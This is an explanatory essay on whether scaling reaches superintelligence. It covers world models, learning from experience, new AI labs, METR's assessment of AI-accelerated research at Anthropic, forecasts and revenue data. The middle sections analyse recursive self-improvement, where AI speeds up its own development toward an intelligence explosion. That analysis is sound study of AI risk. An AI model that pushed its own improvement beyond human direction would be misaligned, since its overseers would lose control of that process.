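Sutskever thinks people judge their progress using a value function that emotions influence and that evolution partly built in. A teenager learning to drive can sense how badly they are driving without an instructor grading every turn. He suggests that emotions work in so many situations because they are simple, although they also fail, as hunger does where food is abundant. A machine's value function would be an advance if it stayed accurate on unfamiliar tasks that take weeks, such as running a negotiation, where a developer cannot collect thousands of finished attempts.

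### World models

A world model takes a situation and a possible action and predicts what will happen next. An agent can use one to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing. *From language models to world models*, by the French data-protection authority CNIL, describes LeCun's version as a model that can predict possible future states of the world.

Language models can do some of this, since predicting a story involves predicting what its characters' actions lead to. They have more difficulty with physical detail. Quill could explain in general how to put a cup on a crowded shelf, but the explanation would not specify how far a robot should turn its wrist. A model that generates video predicts more detail, but much of it, such as how the leaves move outside the window, is impossible to predict and irrelevant to the task. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, gives this as the reason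 that generative methods work well for language but poorly for data from cameras and other sensors, in a statement reprinted in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026).

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns the present image x into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor P, takes that list and an action a, and predicts the list that the encoder will produce for the next image y. Training reduces the difference between the two:

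error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can leave out the leaves, because the model never has to draw the next image. But it could also leave out everything and produce the same list for every image. The predictor would then always be right, and the model would be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and earlier versions of JEPA needed tricks to prevent it.

LeCun and academic colleagues published LeWorldModel in March 2026. It adds just one term to the error, and that term forces the lists for different images to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. French Tech Journal reports that the model has about 15 million parameters, very few by current standards, and plans 48 times as fast as alternatives built on large general-purpose vision models. It handles simple simulated tasks such as pushing a block to a target.

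V-JEPA 2 (2025), which Meta developed while LeCun worked there, was tested on real robots. Meta trained it on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The model controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of trials. It took 16 seconds to plan each action, while a model that predicted video took four minutes. The robot needed pictures of the goal and, for longer tasks, of the intermediate stages.

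Agents can also practise inside world models. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Dreamer 4 (2025) on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. The agent then practised only inside its own predictions. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. Finding a diamond can take more than 20,000 actions, and no earlier agent had done it without playing the real game during training. The low success rate is partly to be expected, since an agent that practises inside predictions also learns from their mistakes.

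A household robot that could clear the table on its first visit to a kitchen, without pictures of each stage, would be good evidence for this approach. World models would also have to do better than language models adapted to the same work. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives a 21% chance that a world model will beat the best language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

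### Learning from experience instead of human text

Dreamer 4 still learned from recordings of people. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton want machines to depend much less on such records. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data cannot contain discoveries that no human has made. They also object to having people grade answers before anyone has tried them, since an expert can reward a cake recipe for looking right, but someone has to eat the cake to find out whether it is good.

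Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn over months or years by acting in the world and receiving rewards from it. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. They expect such agents to develop ways of reasoning that do not imitate human thought. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

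The best evidence that human data can hold a system back comes from Go. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was first trained on human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules. After three days of playing against itself, it beat the older program in 100 games out of 100. But unlike most work, Go has a clear winner and exact rules that a computer can simulate.

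Language models can also create their own training problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent programming puzzles, attempt them, and check its answers by running the code. Without any puzzles from people, a model with 7 billion parameters improved by about ten percentage points on average across coding and mathematics tests. However, the model still got its starting knowledge from people, through pretraining.

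Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of the investment firm Sequoia write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that Silver's new company is building a "superlearner", which will discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, without pretraining.

Silver's system would have difficulty getting started, because a model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10^50 of writing a particular ten-token repair, so it would almost never receive a reward. A child learns without reading the internet, but has inborn abilities and help from other people. The system will need a substitute for these, such as a sequence of tasks that begins with very easy ones. Pretraining followed by a lot of practice looks more practical for most work, though it may leave a model with human habits of thought.

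A system trained without human text would vindicate Silver if it discovered something new and useful outside games and formal mathematics, such as a better way to make a chemical. AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 do not settle whether he is right, because they came from models trained first on human text and then through practice.

### What the new companies have shown

Investors have put about $10 billion into three companies that are looking for new methods.

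| | Method | Money raised | Public results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Secret, but concerned with generalization | About $8 billion | None |
| AMI Labs | World models | $1.03 billion | No product; LeCun and academic colleagues published LeWorldModel |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from experience | $1.1 billion | Mainly news of its team and funding |

SSI, which has the most money, has shown the least. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* reports that by November 25, 2026, the company had about 50 employees and had been working for more than two years, but had released no model, product or paper. In July, Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company would launch a model in August, but none appeared. FutureSearch estimates a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

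According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), outside experts believed that SSI's model could update its parameters while reading a document and had overcome the problem of forgetting. This is a rumour, but the idea is reasonable. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues built a small model that keeps training as it reads. With 128,000 tokens of input, it predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse at finding an exact detail in what it had read, which a payroll assistant would need to do reliably.

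AMI Labs is younger. LeCun left Meta in November 2025, and the company had only twelve employees when it raised its money in March 2026, according to a *New York Times* report cited in heise online's *World model instead of LLM*. FutureSearch's central estimate for AMI Labs' first public release is March 2028.

Silver left DeepMind at about the same time, according to a January report (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). Aesop Academy (2026) puts Ineffable's value at $5.1 billion in April, when it came out of secrecy. Its backers include NVIDIA, Google and Sovereign AI, a British state fund. The company wants agents to discover new knowledge for themselves, according to Sovereign AI (2026). Experienced researchers had joined by September (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). One of them, Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on a 2025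 paper in *Nature* in which a program found its own rule for reinforcement learning, which did better than human-designed rules on 57 Atari games.

Investors evidently trust the founders, but their funding is weak evidence about the methods, since they committed most of the money before there were results to judge. The sums are also small for the industry. The three companies together have raised about as much as Anthropic spent on computing between July and September 2026.

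### How much compute a new idea needs

The smaller budgets matter less if Sutskever is right that important discoveries, such as AlexNet and the transformer, needed little hardware. The largest model in the transformer paper trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, using about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. Training Grok 4 took about 20 million times as many. Sutskever said that o1's reasoning was not the most compute-heavy thing in the world either. LeWorldModel also needs little hardware and can train on a single GPU in a few hours.

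We know about all these ideas because they worked. Patel worried that a laboratory with modest hardware could not tell which of its ideas would keep working at larger scale. Yi Tay and colleagues provided evidence for this in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). They trained ten network designs at a range of sizes, and the best design at one size was often not the best at another. Khatri and colleagues found the same problem with short reinforcement learning runs.

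Suppose a laboratory tests 50 ideas, each with a hundredth of the compute needed to train a full-sized model. Together, the tests use half the compute of one full training run, which a company of SSI's size might manage. But if the ideas rank differently at full scale, the laboratory may discard the best one. It can reduce this risk by testing each idea at several sizes and extrapolating the results, but extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the sizes tested.

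So testing a good idea can cost much more than coming up with it. SSI's deal with NVIDIA fits this view. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes SSI's co-founder Daniel Levy, who wrote that deep learning happens when a small, excellent team "operates a big computer." A breakthrough from a small company would therefore probably need a large company's computers before it changed much.

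### Breakthroughs and increments

The most recent large advance in method was the reasoning model, though people can reasonably disagree about whether it was a breakthrough, because its parts were old. Researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when they write out their steps, and the basic method of reinforcement learning dates from the early 1990s. OpenAI combined the two at a large scale. DeepSeek then used the combination in its R1-Zero model, whose score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71% during reinforcement learning.

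We could call an advance an increment if it lowers the cost of a result that more of the old method would also have produced, and a breakthrough if it produces a result that no affordable amount of the old method would have. By this standard, reasoning models look like a breakthrough, because they solved most of the first ARC-AGI test after years of scaling up pretraining had barely raised scores on it.

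However, the base models may already have had some of this ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when each had one try at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when each had hundreds. This suggests that the training had mostly made good answers more frequent. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a model for much longer and found some tasks that it could do and the base model could not, however many tries the base model had. A technique that at first mostly improves existing abilities can therefore add new ones as developers scale it up.

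Researchers also disagree about which kind of advance has mattered more. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the progress to just two changes. Part of the disagreement comes from the scale at which gains are measured, since those two changes matter most in large training runs.

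Whether the missing piece is a series of incremental improvements or a new principle affects who is likely to find it. The big companies are well equipped to make incremental improvements because they can test many changes at full scale. Patel expected continual learning to arrive this way. In his December 2025 blog post, he compared it to learning from examples in the input, which GPT-3 could already do in 2020 and which developers have been improving ever since. A new principle of the kind Sutskever has in mind could come from anywhere. But NVIDIA's announcement credits Sutskever with leading the research behind o1, and that idea came from inside a large company that was also scaling as fast as it could.

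Sutskever said that if someone finds a whole new way of training models, it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether to call it scaling or just a better use of resources.

### Sutskever's forecast

When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person and becomes superhuman as a result, Sutskever answered, "I think like 5 to 20" years. Counting from the interview, that is late 2030 to late 2045.

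He gave no calculation. He pointed only to the example of human learning, his own undisclosed ideas, and SSI's "quite good progress" over the past year. In the meantime, he expected the large companies to stall in similar ways while still earning "stupendous revenue". Once one company succeeded, the others would know that something different was possible and would try to work out how it had done so.

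The range is at least compatible with the field's history. AlexNet appeared in 2012, the transformer in 2017, GPT-3 in 2020 and o1 in 2024, so advances of that size have arrived about every four years. If the missing method requires one to five more, it would take roughly 5 to 20 years. This is a weak argument, because we chose the list in hindsight and nobody knows how many advances are needed. Sutskever also has a reason to favour such a range, since SSI needs investors to believe that the problem is still unsolved but that a solution is near enough to be worth funding.

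Developments since the interview make the early part of the range more plausible than the late part. Within a year, GPT-6 Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. If learning a job is mostly a longer version of learning a game, even five years may be too long. But the game results are much weaker evidence about when Sutskever's learner will arrive if learning a job depends on skill that builds up over months and can't be captured in notes.

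## Whether useful AI could make the breakthroughs itself

Scaling could lead to superintelligence even if Sutskever is right that scaling up the present recipe will never produce a machine that learns as well as a person. Larger models might become good enough at AI research to find the missing method themselves. Quill could be slower than a person to learn a new job, as long as it helped its makers work out how to build a successor that wasn't.

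Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. OpenAI is openly working towards it. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

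### A loop with three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

1. More capable models do more research work, as if the company had hired more or better researchers.
2. The extra labour increases total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. The extra effort produces more capable models.

Whether the loop fades or accelerates depends on the combined strength of its stages. Suppose each generation of Quill doubles the research labour available to its makers, while the number of people and chips stays the same. Because research needs experiments as well as labour, doubling the labour might multiply research effort by only √2, or 1.41. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so suppose each generation takes 1.6 times as much effort as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.6 ÷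 1.41 = 13.6 months.

If each generation quadruples the labour instead, effort doubles, and the second generation takes 12 × 1.6 ÷ 2 = 9.6 months.

| | Labour, per generation | Effort, per generation | Months for the first four generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop that fades | × 2 | × 1.41 | 12, 13.6, 15.4, 17.4 |
| Loop that accelerates | × 4 | × 2 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |

AI is useful even in the fading loop, since without it the second generation would take 19 months. In the accelerating loop, infinitely many generations would mathematically fit into five years. That can't happen, because training takes time and good ideas may run out, but even a few generations at that accelerating pace could make AI much more capable.

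Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reduces the condition to one number, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in capability raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after review, experiments and other bottlenecks, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. The loop accelerates if R is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Using logarithms of the growth factors, the invented figures for Quill give an R of about 0.74 for the first loop and 1.47 for the second.

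In Burtsev's model, fast progress does not show which kind of loop a company has. More chips or staff can speed up research while R stays below 1, and a loop only just above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. If improvements spread between companies, their combined R can also be above 1 even when each company's own R is below 1. An accelerating loop can die out once a research approach is nearly exhausted, unless someone finds a major new idea. This matters for Sutskever's argument because AI might rapidly perfect the present recipe and then get stuck where he expects people to.

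### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence about a real loop comes from METR. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

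METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

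METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If both central estimates are right, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 70% faster than it used to be. But METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI contributed.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check that evidence. METR adds that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", so the redactions probably do not hide proof.

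Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and depends on companies' goodwill for future assessments. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR's staff had not expected the result, which counts in METR's favour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

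Anthropic's private estimate was also close to METR's. The company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

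Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research labour.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributes half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour needed grows with the square of the speedup, so it has to rise to between four and nine times its original level. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour, about ten times the original level by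 Cotra's rough estimate.

A tenfold speedup would be as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed, which is much better than having ten times as many colleagues. Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is in line with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated the benefit at about twelve times. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

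The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds of the research and compute for one-third, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about five times the labour instead of nine. Other evidence also points to lower figures. In April, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the code figure still implies more than a twofold gain if the new code is as good as the old, though some of Kwa's colleagues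 disagree.

Cotra also considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, so that faster researchers build models that speed them up even more. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. Extrapolating this way means assuming that R is above 1, which a single year of faster progress can't establish.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has measured the first stage of the loop more directly, by checking how often its agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

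Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. These rates are hard to compare over time because researchers choose what to delegate. As agents improve, researchers hand over harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress. They also keep back work they expect an agent to do badly, so the rates don't apply to research as a whole.

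Use of AI agents has grown even faster than their success. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices. In the November report, the median is $2,400. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because people had started asking agents instead.

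People still made most of the decisions. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention. In this respect, the agents resembled a large staff of fast assistants more than a research director. Searching for a new learning principle would require choosing which strange idea deserves a month of computing, and there is little evidence in the published figures that agents can choose well.

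### Whether AI caused the speed-up

nostalgebraist suspects that METR measured something else, namely Anthropic's late adoption of the reinforcement learning that had roughly doubled OpenAI's pace in 2024. If AI agents had added a second doubling on top of that one, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. They aren't. Nobody credited agents with OpenAI's doubling either, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

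One of METR's own results fits this account. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times, as we would expect if the other developers had sped up earlier. METR instead suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks.

METR also agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to the pace in October 2026, when the easy gains from a new method might have run out. Cotra's point about ideas getting harder to find supports this, since sustaining a faster pace then requires a source of extra labour. But OpenAI seems to have kept up its faster pace long after 2024 with much weaker agents. A good new method can apparently sustain faster progress for a year or so on its own, and Anthropic's speed-up had lasted only about a year when METR measured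 it.

Model size may explain another part. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, but its case depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes that someone could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump with no lasting change in pace.

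Davidson points out that doubters cannot dismiss the evidence entirely. Progress did get faster, so some stage of the loop must be stronger than people thought. If AI labour was not responsible, the same research effort produced more capability than expected, so that stage is the third rather than the first. This is correct, but a gain from one good method is a one-time gain unless more such methods follow, and it strengthens the loop only if they do.

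If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's rate of progress should stay about the same or fall as the gains from reinforcement learning shrink. If AI is driving that progress and the feedback loop is strong, the rate should rise again in 2027.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but doubts that this can lead to runaway improvement. He estimates from the available data that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In Burtsev's terms, this estimate would put R between 0.1 and 0.2. If each generation takes 1.6 times as much effort as the last, as in the example, each generation of AI would make research only 5% to 10% more productive.

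Naam bases his case on diminishing returns. Companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep progress steady, so they may need better AI just to maintain the pace. He expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, but without a sudden leap to superintelligence.

Naam published this in September, six weeks before METR's assessment, and part of his argument was that nobody could see runaway acceleration. METR's findings weaken that part. If METR is right about AI's share, they also suggest a much stronger first stage than Naam's estimate implies. They don't refute his main claim, because Anthropic was adding chips and people throughout the year, and with those additions progress can double for a while even in a loop that would fade without them. Naam says that better data could change his mind, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

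The most concrete limit is compute for experiments. Copies of Quill could propose a thousand training methods in an afternoon, but someone has to run them on chips to find out which work. If a research project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers would finish it only twice as fast.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing given to Astra experiments fell by 59% the following week. Other experiments took up about 85% of the freed computing, so researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear.

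Davidson thinks METR's results rule out the strongest version of this objection, in which the slowest-growing input sets the pace of research. Anthropic's progress sped up even though its compute did not start growing faster. But a limit that appears somewhat later remains plausible. In the example of the project that is half waiting, the limit would be exactly the twofold speed-up that METR reported. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Better AI might also get around the limit by choosing experiments more carefully and so wasting less compute.

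Davidson has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He writes that this "still could go either way." Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

### Efficiencies and new principles

Research can get much faster without anyone finding what Sutskever thinks is missing. Most published evidence of AI improving AI concerns efficiency. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast the following April. This is a large engineering improvement, but a network trained with the faster code still needs just as many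 examples to learn a skill.

A program described in Silver and Oh's 2025 *Nature* paper found a rule for reinforcement learning that is perhaps the closest a machine has come to discovering a new learning principle. The rule improved on people's ideas about how machines should learn. But the program was not a general AI researcher, since people designed the space of possible rules it searched and games supplied a score for each attempt.

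No public evidence shows a language model discovering a comparable principle by itself. Companies have good reason to keep such discoveries secret, and if they are doing so, the lack of public evidence means little. But METR saw much of what Anthropic withheld from the public and still judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Some researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

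AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 give some reason to believe that useful AI could make the breakthroughs itself, since AI research also has results that a program can check. Patel (2026) bases his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* partly on AI's progress in fields with such results.

How far the comparison holds depends on which breakthrough is missing. Sample efficiency is easy to test, because an agent can train a small model on 100 million words, measure its loss, change the method and try again the same day. Agents could try thousands of variations, although some of the variations that did best would fail at larger scale. Continual learning is much harder to test, because it means checking whether a system gets better at a job over many months. A test that takes an afternoon might reward something else, such as good note-taking. AI could therefore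 make a breakthrough in sample efficiency well before one in continual learning, unless a more sample-efficient learner turns out to solve most of the continual learning problem.

Small efficiencies may still help to find a principle. If experiments take a fifth of the computing, a company can test five times as many ideas on the same chips, which loosens the limit in Davidson's second stage. The gain is probably largest for ideas that work at small scale. If an idea shows its value only in very large runs, a company may still be able to try only a few like it, even with a fivefold saving.

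### What forecasters concluded

Dwarkesh Patel had spent about a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But on November 13 he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027.

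Patel still thinks the missing abilities matter. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. But he now believes that AI researchers will overcome such weaknesses soon, which is the indirect route. His forecast therefore depends on AI being able to do the research before it has the abilities the research is meant to produce.

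Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even the lower one calls for serious preparation.

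In the spring, a larger group gave much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports when AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| | Asked in | Milestone | Forecast |
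|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yields AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Median superforecaster | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
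| Median expert | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The panel's dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, so they would be later if they allowed for the chance that it does not. The panel's milestone is in one way easier than Patel's, since a 90th-percentile lawyer is less skilled than the best lawyer in the world. This makes the gap of almost twenty years more striking.

Part of the gap comes from timing. The panel answered before the Navier–Stokes proof, the Riemann proof and METR's assessment, and some of its members would presumably give earlier dates now. But Erdil had seen all of these by late November and still chose 2040. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

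## How much useful AI could change without superintelligence

Suppose neither people nor AI systems find the missing breakthroughs, and more scale only extends what current models can already do. Sutskever expected companies in this position to earn enormous revenue anyway, but he told Patel he was less sure about their profits, because companies with similar products would have to work hard to set themselves apart. The accounts for 2026 fit his description fairly well, even though the technology has not stalled.

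### What customers pay

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so it had to publish its finances. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for July to September was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is still private, but press reports of what it told investors put its revenue for the same months at $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compares the two companies.

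| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |

The adjusted results exclude employees' stock-based pay and, for Anthropic, charitable donations. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI's stock-based pay was $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it would bring OpenAI's loss to $13.5 billion. The revenue figures are not quite comparable either, because Anthropic includes sales through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partners' sales.

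Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, mostly because of an accounting rule. The company had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

Anthropic's customers evidently keep paying after they have tried its products. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the past year. Some of that money presumably went to experiments that customers will abandon, but such experiments probably don't account for most of it.

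These are still small sums for the world economy. At that quarter's rate, the two companies together would take in about $108 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. Spending on data centres is much larger. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined $650 billion or so that year, mostly in data centres and their equipment, and the whole industry now invests roughly $1 trillion a year. Anthropic alone has committed to $900.9 billion of future spending on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The same article cites a European Central Bank estimate that large technology companies had over $4 trillion of commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets.

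### Evidence from workplaces

Revenue shows that customers expect a benefit, but not how large the benefit is. *Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives from representative samples of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

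Executives can misjudge this, as the programmers in METR's 2025 study did when they believed AI had made them faster. But the survey is compatible with the much larger gains researchers find on particular tasks. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times. By comparing agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, they found it raised problems solved per hour by about 15%. A firm that gets the same improvement on work that takes up a tenth of its hours saves only 1.3% of its time.

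The evidence on jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) to follow employment after ChatGPT appeared. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, fell by about 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar fall in employment. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and found no average effect on either. They could rule out effects larger than 2%. Both results could be right, because firms may stop hiring beginners long before they cut the pay or hours of existing employees.

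National statistics show some signs of faster growth. Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that American productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with 1.4% a year over the previous decade. A single year is weak evidence, since productivity also rises when firms hire less for reasons unrelated to AI. Data centre construction also makes it harder to tell how much growth comes from using AI, because construction adds to a country's output even if nobody uses the building.

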